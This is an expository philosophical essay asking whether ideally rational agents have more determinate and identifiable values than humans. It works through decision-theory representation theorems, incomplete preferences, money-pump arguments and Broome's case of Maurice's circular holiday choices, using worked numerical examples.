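# Whether ideally rational agents have more determinate values than humans

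## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its standard model is an agent whose preferences never contradict one another and whose choices always serve them. People who use the model often suppose that such an agent's values would be easier to identify than a human's. Humans are weak-willed (they act against their own judgement of what is best) and inconsistent over time, whereas everything a perfectly rational agent does should point towards the same goal.

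Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, states the part of this view that concerns humans. He proposes cooperating with agents in parts of the universe that nobody on Earth can observe, which requires some idea of what they value. He writes that it is generally hard to extract preferences from an agent that cannot state its goal and is not von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) rational, meaning that its choices under risk don't conform to a short list of consistency axioms. "Humans surely are not vNM-rational", and even a complete model of such an agent would not make clear-cut values easy to extract. He explains this by evolution. Preferences are tools for raising an organism's fitness, and an organism has no more need to inspect them than to inspect its own digestion. They are also unlikely to form a coherent whole because they arose separately. Nearly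 every animal avoids harm, for example, while holding a grudge helps only social animals that can remember who wronged them.

The statement joins two conditions with an "and", so it does not cover an inconsistent agent that could accurately state its goal. Oesterheld also does not say that a rational agent's values are easy to extract, which is a separate claim that needs its own argument. He moves from the worry that human values are hard to find to the worry that there may be no coherent set of them to find. Testing the claim requires keeping these two problems separate.

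### Preferences, utilities, policies and rewards

Suppose Ana can cycle to work, catch the bus or walk, and she likes cycling best and walking least. These are preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to somebody, concern value rather than fact, and rank one thing against another. A preference in this sense is a state of mind, so Ana can prefer cycling even when she can't cycle because her bicycle is locked in a friend's garage. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, without reference to mental states, but economists have mostly not followed him. Under his definition, it would be trivial that choices reveal preferences.

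A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent's choices maximise the expected number. Suppose Ana's numbers are 10 for cycling, 6 for the bus and 0 for walking. One morning she can catch the bus now or try a bicycle-hire rack that may be empty. If it is, she will have missed the bus and must walk. The rack is worth trying if the chance of finding a bicycle is above 60%, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. The numbers 25, 17 and 5 give the same threshold, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Modern theorists start from the agent's preferences and construct the numbers to fit them, whereas early economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure and used it to explain preferences.

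Ana's policy is a description of what she would do in every situation, including ones that never arise. She cycles when it is dry, takes the bus in the rain, and walks if the drivers strike.

A reward function assigns numbers to situations and actions, and the theorist treats the agent as pursuing their total over time. Say a dry ride brings Ana 3, a bus journey 1, and a Sunday evening spent mending a puncture −4. Mending the tyre lets her ride instead of taking the bus, which gains her 2 on each dry working day that follows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) writes the total as G = Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where R is the reward for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ and landing in situation sₜ₊₁, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If γ is 0.9 a day, five dry rides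 are worth about 7.4 more than five bus journeys, and Ana mends the tyre. With the same rewards but a γ of 0.5, they are worth only 1.9 more, and she leaves it flat. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour of this kind.

None of these definitions requires a mind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) allows that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal, such as a room at 70 degrees, though he would not say it has desires in the ordinary sense. "What an agent values" can likewise be read without implying such desires.

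### Determinacy, identifiability and predictability

An agent's values are determinate if there is a single fact about what it values, ignoring differences that do not matter. They are identifiable if an observer with unlimited data of some stated kind could recover them. The agent is predictable if an observer can forecast what it will do.

The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, distinguished determinacy from identifiability. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and tries to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis said he was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out. The interpreter was only a way of dramatising that question.

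A person can have a gap in her preferences even if her values are determinate. Perhaps she has never compared two options, but reflection would lead her to exactly one answer. In that case, there is a fact about her values that she has yet to discover. But reflection might lead to different answers depending on how it went, or never lead to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If no amount of thought would help her decide, there is no hidden ranking for an observer to uncover.

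The phrase "differences that do not matter" can be made exact, and Skalse and colleagues do so for reward functions. Let f stand for the process that turns a reward function into data. An observer who sees the data can narrow the candidates down to those that would have produced the same data, and no further. Now let g stand for whatever the observer wants to work out from the answer, for instance the best policy. The leftover ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that agree on f also agree on g:

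f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⟹ g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Whether two sets of values count as the same depends partly on what the observer wants to use them for. Doubling all Ana's rewards changes none of her journeys, so somebody planning her journeys can ignore the difference, but somebody asking whether she enjoys cycling more than her neighbour does cannot.

Values can be determinate without being identifiable. For example, Ana may firmly prefer mountains to the sea, but even a thousand years of data on her commute would not reveal that preference.

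A chess player's goal can be known even when the player's moves cannot be predicted. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win, as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier used Kasparov as the example in *Belief in Intelligence*. An amateur asked to guess Kasparov's next move can only name the move that looks best to an amateur, and would name the same move for a weaker grandmaster in the same position.

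Conversely, an observer can predict everything a person does without being able to tell what she values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who already knows a person's entire policy and so can learn nothing more by watching her. The policy results from both a reward function and what they call a planner, the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. Ana's bus journeys in the rain therefore fit a dislike of getting wet and, equally well, a love of cycling in the rain combined with a planner that reliably makes her take the bus instead.

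Finally, an agent can be predictable while its values are indeterminate. Lewis mentions a compulsive thief with confused desires. A store detective may know exactly what the thief will do next, even though no account of what the thief wants makes good sense of everything he does, and several accounts do about equally badly. The only dependence across all these cases is that values must be determinate to be identifiable, because there must be a fact about what an agent values before anyone can discover it.

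### The ideal agent and the idealised person

An ideal agent satisfies the consistency axioms and makes no errors in pursuing its goals. It need not resemble any actual person, so an agent that wants only paperclips qualifies if it wants them consistently. An idealised person, by contrast, is what a particular person would be like with fuller information and better reasoning.

An ideal agent is easily confused with an idealised person. In a case from Oesterheld, a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water without knowing that it is poisoned. An ideal agent with her beliefs and thirst would also ask for it, because being consistent would not tell the agent about the poison. The idealised woman would know about the poison and leave the water alone. Conversely, someone could learn every relevant fact about the pyramids and the panda and still be unable to rank the two losses, so idealising them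 would not make them an ideal agent. A theorem about ideal agents applies to an idealised person only if information and reflection would also make that person's preferences complete and consistent, which is a substantial assumption.

### What the observer has to go on

An observer needs at least a record of the agent's choices to work from. The agent's full policy also includes what it would have done in every circumstance that never came up. No real observer knows the full policy, but theorists assume the observer does so that they can ask what would still be unknown.

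Ana's statements are another source of evidence about her values. She can tell us what she likes, or which of two journeys she would rather make. But talking is also a kind of behavior, and what she says is evidence of her values only if she is sincere and knows what she values. Lewis thought that a person's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy. He suspected that a similar principle held for desires, but admitted that he did not quite see how to state it.

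According to Chalmers, the philosopher Donald Davidson limited his interpreter to facts about the agent's behaviour, while Lewis allowed his to use every physical fact about the agent, including what happens inside the head. Artificial neural networks have made a computational version possible, in which the interpreter knows the network's structure, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activity on each input and its history. People who have an AI system's weights can come close to knowing all of this, but nobody knows nearly as much about a human brain.

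Adding data about an agent's internal workings cannot make its reward function more ambiguous. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a body of data is at least as ambiguous about the reward function as the data themselves, so a record of choices can never identify the reward function more precisely than the policy that generated it. Yet internal states do not come labelled as goals. Chalmers points out that a network in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing killing humans or not killing them, and that the same proposition could be a goal, a belief or a mere supposition. To tell which, the observer needs a theory of what makes a state a desire. One classic proposal is that a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. An observer who relies on this proposal must still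 interpret the system's behaviour and assume that the behaviour is sensible.

None of these data are available for Oesterheld's distant agents, so he has to guess at their values from evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution. He remarks that a rough model may be enough, since people can help one another without being able to describe their own values in detail.

### The argument in five premises

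With the terms in place, the popular claim can be written as an argument.

1. An ideal agent satisfies the consistency axioms.
2. The axioms fix a unique utility function for any agent that satisfies them.
3. That function is what the agent values.
4. An observer can recover the function.
5. Humans do not satisfy the axioms, so this route to their values is closed.

The conclusion is that an ideal agent's values are more determinate than a human's and easier to identify. Premises 1 to 3 support the claim about determinacy, and adding premise 4 supports the claim about identifiability.

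Premise 1 is true by definition if "ideal" just means "consistent". It is a substantive claim only if better reasoning, or greater capability, pushes an agent towards the axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers trying to make AI act on human values have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced systems will maximise expected utility, even though people often do not. The paper denies that rationality requires this. "What the consistency axioms fix and what they leave open" covers the theoretical side of the dispute, and "Whether more capable AI systems have more consistent preferences" covers the measurements.

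The first of those sections also tests premise 2, for which Lewis offers some support. He traced the thief's kind of indeterminacy to imperfect fit, where no interpretation satisfies every constraint and different compromises are equally good. An agent that fits the constraints perfectly avoids this kind of indeterminacy. It could still be indeterminate if two different interpretations both fitted perfectly. Lewis had no argument to rule this out, only what he called a credo: if someone proved that two perfect solutions were possible, he would conclude that some constraint was still missing.

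Premise 3 treats a summary of an agent's preferences as an account of what the agent cares about. If theorists build utility functions to fit preferences, the premise needs an argument that these functions do more than record those preferences. "Whether any behaviour can be read as pursuing some goal" examines how much more they do. "What optimal behaviour reveals about a reward function" tests premise 4 on the most favourable case, an agent that makes no mistakes.

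Philosophers of mind have already debated an argument similar to these four steps. Lewis and Davidson both relied on theorems showing that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can deduce numerical beliefs and desires that represent the agent. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, reply that every existing theorem of this type has at least one of three problems: it leaves several incompatible interpretations standing, it requires more consistency than any actual agent has, or it needs information that the physical facts cannot provide. The first problem threatens premise 2, and the third threatens premise 4. The second is fatal to a theory meant to cover ordinary people, but not to the argument above, whose fifth premise is that ordinary people fall short. It would damage that argument only if ideal agents fell short as well, which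 Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also maintain.

Premise 5 needs the most work. Few dispute that people violate the axioms, but it is a much stronger claim that these violations make their values impossible to find out, because if one method of finding them fails, another might still work. A person might have settled preferences that she sometimes fails to act on, as "Weakness of will and the search for a person's true preferences" discusses. "Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors" explains the main obstacle to finding such preferences, and "Inferring preferences with explicit models of human error" covers attempts to overcome it. "Whether an idealised person has a single set of values" considers whether information and reflection would make a person's values determinate, as consistency was supposed to.

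## What the consistency axioms fix and what they leave open

The theorem behind premise 2, that the consistency axioms fix a unique utility function, dates from 1944. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent who compares lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They required the agent's preferences to meet four conditions.

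- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

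Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. The only other functions that work are positive affine transformations of u, which have the form au + b, where a is positive (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

Suppose Ana would rather spend a week in the mountains (A) than in a city (B), and a week in a city than one by the sea (C). An observer who knows only this ranking could write down 15, 12 and 5, or 15, 6 and 5, or any other three falling numbers. To learn how close the city comes to the mountains, the observer offers Ana either the city for certain or a ticket that gives her the mountains with probability p and the sea otherwise. At p = 0.9 she takes the ticket, at 0.5 she takes the city, and at 0.7 she doesn't mind which she gets. The observer is free to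 set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and then

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Multiplying by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 12 and 5, which fit equally well, since 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12. The numbers 15, 6 and 5 no longer fit. On every scale that fits, the step from the sea to the city is 7/3 of the step from the city to the mountains.

The method uses all the axioms. Completeness guarantees that Ana has an answer at every p, and continuity guarantees that some p leaves her indifferent. Transitivity rules out cycles in her preferences. Independence lets the observer reuse the 0.7 in any other lottery that includes a week in a city as a prize.

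As with the rewards for her journeys, these numbers can't be used to compare Ana with her neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that two people can have the same point of indifference even when one person's options range from living hell to a dream come true and the other's only from bad to quite bad.

### When the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs

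Ana's tickets had their probabilities printed on them, but in most choices an agent has to rely on her own beliefs about what is likely. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for such choices. His agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Going out without an umbrella, for instance, leads to a pleasant walk if it stays dry and a soaking if it rains. If the agent's preferences over acts satisfy six axioms, she can be represented as maximising expected utility. The probability function that represents her beliefs is then unique, and her utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

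Savage inferred beliefs from choices between bets. If Ana can have a free dinner if it rains tomorrow or the same dinner if it stays dry, and she picks the rain bet, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. One of the axioms ensures that events can be split as finely as the observer likes, for example by tossing a coin repeatedly. Comparing rain with such events gives the numerical probability Ana assigns to it.

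All of this assumes that a dinner is worth the same to Ana whatever the weather. If she enjoys eating out far more on a dry evening, she might pick the dry bet while expecting rain. Savage therefore needed utility to be state-independent, meaning that it depends on the outcome and not on the state. His axiom of state neutrality is a weaker condition, which requires only that she rank outcomes in the same order in every state. Ana could prefer dinner to lunch in any weather and still enjoy both more when it is dry.

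A small example shows why the gap matters. Suppose Ana thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and her utilities are 8 for a dinner, 7 for a concert, 4 for a lunch and 2 for a coffee. A "dinner ticket" gives her dinner if it rains and coffee if it doesn't. A "concert ticket" gives her lunch if it rains and the concert if it doesn't. Now suppose instead that she thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, and that her utilities are 0.625 times as large if it rains and 2.5 times as large if it doesn't.

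| Probabilities (rain, dry) | Dinner ticket | Concert ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 | 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 17.5 = 5.5 |

The two accounts agree about every possible ticket because each multiplier is the old probability divided by the new one (0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5). *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft by the philosopher Edward Elliott, gives the general method. If the probability p(s) of each state s is replaced with any other non-zero probability c(s), and the utilities in that state are multiplied by p(s)/c(s), the preferences stay the same. So Savage's probabilities are unique only among accounts that make utility state-independent, and Ana's choices between acts cannot show that such an account is true of her.

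This difference matters. On the second account, Ana gets four times as much out of everything on a dry day, so a friend who moved her dinner to a dry evening would benefit her. On the first account, the move would make her no better off.

Savage's theorem requires preferences over every way of pairing outcomes with states. If a theorist includes the weather in the outcome and treats "dinner on a dry evening" as a separate prize, the agent must have preferences about an act that delivers dinner on a dry evening when it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such acts nonsensical and doubts that a rational agent should have preferences about them.

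### A more realistic theory with less uniqueness

Savage's theory also works properly only if the agent's choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit would naturally take the states to be the lengths of life she might have, but smoking changes those probabilities.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided both problems by having the agent rank propositions, including propositions about what she does. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition holds:

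Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p).

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory doesn't need impossible acts, and it lets probabilities depend on what the agent does. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem in the 1960s, but the theorem narrows down an agent's probabilities and desirabilities much less than Savage's does. Even if an agent satisfies every axiom, several probability functions can fit its preferences, along with desirability functions that are not rescalings of one another.

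Suppose Ana cares only about tomorrow's weather. A dry day has desirability 1, a wet day has desirability −1, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Learning nothing new has desirability 0. Learning that either the day will be dry, or it will be wet and a fair coin will land heads, has desirability (0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 1)/0.75, or about 0.33. The table compares this account with two others.

| Probabilities (dry, wet) | Dry | Dry, or wet with heads | No news | Wet |
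|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.28 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 0 | −0.625 |

All three give these propositions the same order of preference, and they would agree on any others about the weather and the coin. Yet one describes a woman who is fairly sure of a dry day and would hate a wet one, and another describes a woman who expects rain and would be delighted to be wrong, so they disagree even about which weather is more likely. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that such disagreements are unavoidable here because, on the infinite domain that Bolker's theorem requires, any two probability functions that rank all propositions in the same order of likelihood are identical.

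The construction multiplies the probability of each proposition by 1 + k·Des and divides its desirability by the same factor. The table uses k = 0.6 and k = −0.6. If desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, any nonzero k would make some probability negative, so uniqueness returns for agents whose preferences are unbounded.

There are ways to restore uniqueness for everyone else. The philosopher James Joyce would add axioms about which propositions the agent finds likelier, and Richard Bradley extends her preferences to conditional propositions ("if this, then that"). Joyce doesn't regard the missing uniqueness as a defect, since he sees no reason why reasonable conditions on preferences should settle what somebody believes. If he is right, premise 2 also requires facts about the agent's beliefs, which an observer who has only her preferences lacks.

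### Whether the functions describe the agent

All the accounts so far have represented Ana as maximising expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that preferences which fit an expected utility maximiser also fit an agent who follows a different rule and whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

For example, suppose we multiply Ana's original probabilities by 9 and add 1. Her degrees of belief in rain and in dry weather both become 5.5, and certainty becomes 10. These are no longer probabilities, because rain and dry weather add up to 11 instead of 10. But suppose she also changes how she values a ticket. For each prize, she multiplies its utility by her degree of belief in getting it and subtracts the utility once, then adds up the results. The dinner ticket comes to (5.5 × 8 − 8) + (5.5 × 2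 − 2) = 45 and the concert ticket to (5.5 × 4 − 4) + (5.5 × 7 − 7) = 49.5. Both are nine times the old expected utility, so her choices are the same as before.

The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object more generally to treating a representation of something as a description of it. We can represent a cash machine as a bank clerk, but it isn't one. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and has preferences that satisfy every axiom. He then acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty while somehow keeping his old preferences. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

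We can draw conclusions about Holmes's mind from the theorem only if we also assume that the functions describe an agent's real beliefs and desires whenever the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is unsupported if it is a factual claim, because nobody has observed such agents, and they could have arrived at consistent preferences in any number of ways. If it is instead a definition of "belief" and "desire", it can't be false, but they argue that it is uninteresting unless someone shows that the words still refer to what people ordinarily mean by them.

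The argument under test has a partial answer. An ideal agent, as defined earlier, also makes no errors in pursuing its goals, and Holmes with Moriarty's desires makes errors all the time, so he isn't an ideal agent. But that conclusion depends on the clause about errors, which doesn't follow from the axioms. The clause also presupposes that the agent has goals that are separate from its preferences and that it could fail to serve. An observer who finds that an agent's preferences are perfectly consistent would still have to check whether they serve its goals.

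That leaves Zynda's agent, who makes no mistakes by her own odd rule. Zynda responded by treating as real only what all the accounts have in common, such as Ana's thinking one thing likelier than another. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this throws away too much, because people also think some things *much* likelier than others, and this affects how quickly they choose. You'd hardly pause over whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you'd take longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney as the alien.

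Elliott's reply keeps such facts by comparing degrees of belief with lengths. On the usual scale, planks of 1 and 2 metres laid end to end measure 3 metres. One could instead record each length as a power of ten, giving 10 and 100, and multiply them to get 1,000 for the pair. The planks would be the same on either scale. Elliott argues that, in the same way, Zynda's numbers and his altered rule describe the same state of mind as the probabilities and the usual rule, and that "much likelier" can be translated between the two formats.

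Not every rival account can be dismissed this way. Suppose one agent thinks an event has a 25% chance, and another believes it to degree 0.5 but, out of caution, squares that number when weighing gambles. If this pattern holds for every event, they will have the same preferences. Elliott counts them as psychologically different on the standard interpretation, because only one of them has an attitude to risk that affects her choices. He says the same of the state-dependent account of Ana. So Zynda's example doesn't threaten premise 2, because its differences don't matter, but state-dependent utility still threatens it.

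### Whether rationality requires the axioms

Premise 1 needs an argument if "ideal" means more than "consistent", and the case for it differs from axiom to axiom.

Transitivity has the best-known defence, the money pump. Suppose Ben prefers a car B to his car A, prefers C to B, and prefers A to C. He swaps A for B and B for C, and then pays a dollar to swap C for A. He now has his original car and a dollar less, and he can repeat the trades. Levine adds that competition may eliminate agents that can be exploited this way, leaving agents that look like utility maximisers even if nobody designed them to be.

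Continuity looks doubtful when an outcome is terrible. Many people deny that they would accept any risk of death for $10, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Some agents might nevertheless have good reason to violate the axiom. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes that an AI system should put obeying a shutdown instruction ahead of any amount of success at its task. The paper represents this priority with an ordered list of utilities, in which later entries only break ties. Such an agent has determinate values, even though no utility function that assigns each lottery a single number can represent them.

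The economist Maurice Allais produced the standard challenge to independence in the 1950s. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If nothing has utility 0, their preference for the certain $2,400 implies

0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500),

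and their other preference implies the reverse. No utility function fits both. People defend the pattern by saying that a 1% risk of ending up with nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for sure, and decision theorists still disagree about whether that is a mistake.

### Completeness and the money pump

Completeness matters most for determinacy, because an agent who violates it need not contradict herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether a rational agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If preferences are defined by choices, as Samuelson proposed, she trivially can, because she has to choose something. But many philosophers think rationality constrains the judgements a person makes without requiring her to make one about everything.

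Such a gap is different from indifference. If Ana were indifferent between the two outcomes, any small improvement to one of them, such as a free box of books for the new readers, would make her prefer it. If she has a gap, she may still prefer neither outcome after the books are added.

In the holiday example, suppose that she takes the ticket when the chance of the mountains is above 0.8 and the city when it is below 0.6. In between, she has no preference but doesn't consider the options equal either. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the utility of the city can now be any number from 0.6 to 0.8. A set of utility functions represents her, and she prefers one lottery to another only when all the functions in the set agree on it. She still definitely prefers the mountains to the sea, so her values are determinate for some comparisons but not for others.

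A trader might be able to exploit her. Suppose she holds a ticket with a 72% chance of the mountains. The trader offers her the city for it, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer her ticket. The trader then offers her a ticket with a 70% chance of the mountains in exchange for the city, and she accepts again. By her own standards, her new ticket is worse than the one she started with. A defender of completeness concludes that a rational agent would have no gaps in her preferences.

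The money-pump argument is weaker for completeness than for transitivity. It usually assumes that an agent will trade whenever she finds the new option at least as good as the old one. Ana doesn't find the city at least as good as her ticket, because she hasn't ranked them. To exploit her, the trader needs the stronger assumption that she will swap whenever she doesn't prefer what she already has, and her preferences don't require her to do that.

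She can also protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the 72% ticket for the city, she would refuse the 70% ticket. She could have foreseen the offers and made a plan, which answers the objection that the 72% ticket is gone and so shouldn't affect what she does now. Keeping her ticket and ending up in the city are both acceptable plans, but ending up with the 70% ticket is not, because it is worse than keeping the one she has. She only has to choose an acceptable plan and stick to it.

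The money pump therefore gives her a reason to coordinate her choices, but it doesn't show that she must fill the gap in her preferences. This fits Jeffrey's weaker requirement, which most decision theorists accept, that it be possible to complete a rational agent's preferences without breaking the other rules. Ana meets it, since she could set the city at 0.65 or at 0.75. If Jeffrey's requirement is all that rationality demands, an agent can be perfectly rational and still lack a unique utility function.

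### What happens when such an agent has to choose

Life often forces a choice between options that a person can't rank, and so do many experiments. Benavoli and colleagues prove a lemma about how the result looks from outside. They consider a fully rational person with two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, who resolves conflicts between them by maximising w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂. The weight w varies a little from one decision to the next. It has an average of t, and a number s measures how steady it is. When s is large, the probability that she picks x over y is approximately

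Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ), with τ² = t(1 − t)/s.

Here d₁ and d₂ are x's utility minus y's under the first and second utility functions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose Ana gives to charity and cares about both education and health. One project is better than another by 2 on education and worse by 2 on health. With t = 0.6 and s = 24, its weighted advantage is 0.4 and τ is 0.1, so she picks it with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If she is asked repeatedly, she will pick the other project about one time in six. An observer who assumes that she has a single utility function will mistake those choices for errors.

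The pattern does differ from ordinary noise. If a project were better by 0.4 on both counts, its weighted advantage would be the same 0.4, but Ana would pick it every time. In a standard model of noisy choice, where the noise has a fixed size, she would make mistakes equally often in both cases. An observer could look for this difference, but only after considering that there might be two utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they can't compare the options, and note that the preference data used to train AI systems generally omits that answer.

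The lemma requires the weight to vary. If Ana always used exactly 0.6, her forced choices would be consistent, and an observer would attribute a single utility function to her, but that function would reflect how she breaks deadlocks. Reversals in a person's choices are therefore poor evidence that she is irrational, and an agent that never reverses itself may still have no complete ranking behind its choices.

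## Whether any behaviour can be read as pursuing some goal

According to Premise 3, the utility function that fits an agent's preferences is what the agent values. In the case of Holmes with Moriarty's desires, a function fitted a man's preferences but misdescribed what he wanted. A separate worry is that such functions are too easy to find. If a theorist can construct one for any behaviour, we can't learn what an agent values, or whether it values anything, by finding one.

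### Maurice's holidays

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who chooses staying at home over going to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. His choices run in a circle, like Ben's with the three cars. Broome returned to the problem in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993).

Maurice denies that he is confused. If he stayed at home to avoid the mountains, he would look like a coward, but nobody would call him a coward for skipping Rome. So he treats staying at home as two different outcomes, depending on what he has turned down, and his ranking is

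home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

This ranking has no circle in it, and it produces all three of his choices.

Splitting an outcome like this is often right. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps whichever one she leaves. The guest picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples she politely takes the small one. Hardly anyone would call her irrational, because she cares about manners as well as fruit, and a description that mentions only the fruit leaves the manners out.

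But the same method would make anyone's choices count as consistent. If we split each of Maurice's three holidays according to what he turned down, we get six outcomes, and each of his three choices is between two outcomes that appear in no other choice. We can then assign 1 to whichever outcome he picks and 0 to the one he refuses, and the numbers will fit whatever he does. With ten holidays there are 45 pairs and 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of choice. Only 3,628,800 of these patterns, about one in ten million, satisfy transitivity if we don't split the holidays, but all of them do if we split them.

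Transitivity still applies to the split outcomes, but no choice could reveal a violation. Maurice may have a preference between "home instead of Rome" and mountaineering, but nobody can offer him that choice, because if mountaineering is the alternative, he isn't turning down Rome. Broome concludes that without a rule about which differences between outcomes may matter, the axioms don't constrain any preference a person could act on.

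He suggests two such rules. Under one, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Under the other, a theorist may split outcomes freely, but the agent must be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. Both rules require a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Whether Maurice is rational therefore depends on whether not wanting to look like a coward is a good reason for his preferences.

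### Replies on behalf of Hume

David Hume held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger makes no mistake of reason, and Broome was arguing against Hume's followers. A moderate Humean accepts any preference that is consistent with the person's other preferences. Such a Humean can't adopt either of Broome's rules, because both condemn some preferences taken on their own. But without a rule of this kind, every pattern of choice counts as consistent, so Broome thinks the moderate Humean must either accept every pattern or stop being a Humean.

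The philosopher James Dreier replied that we could ask Maurice about the choice he can never face. If he would rather have "home instead of Rome" than mountaineering, then the comparison with mountaineering does spoil home for him, and his choices are rational. They are not rational if he just hadn't noticed that his preferences run in a circle.

Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing more than staying at home, and Rome more than skiing, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Having home as the alternative makes Rome worse for her, while home is just as good as before. She would therefore fail Dreier's test, even though her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. Dreier could extend the test to every comparison between split outcomes, which for three holidays would mean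 asking about twelve impossible choices.

Another reply, from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is that people want things for their properties. An evening at the cinema might be fun for John and also disappoint his mother, who wanted to spend it with him. Decision theory starts from a person's attitudes to whole outcomes and doesn't settle when two outcomes count as the same. Pettit concludes that the theory depends on our ordinary understanding of people to fill this gap.

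Mamou's own defence of the Humean is that decision theorists always begin with a description of the choice and assume that it includes everything the agent cares about. A textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball, for example, assumes that the gambler gets no pleasure from the colour. If the description with three holidays is complete, Maurice is irrational, and if the one with four outcomes is complete, he is rational. They can't both be complete, and Mamou thinks that deciding between them requires a separate theory of representation, which philosophers have yet to develop, and that Humeans only make a claim about what follows once the description is settled.

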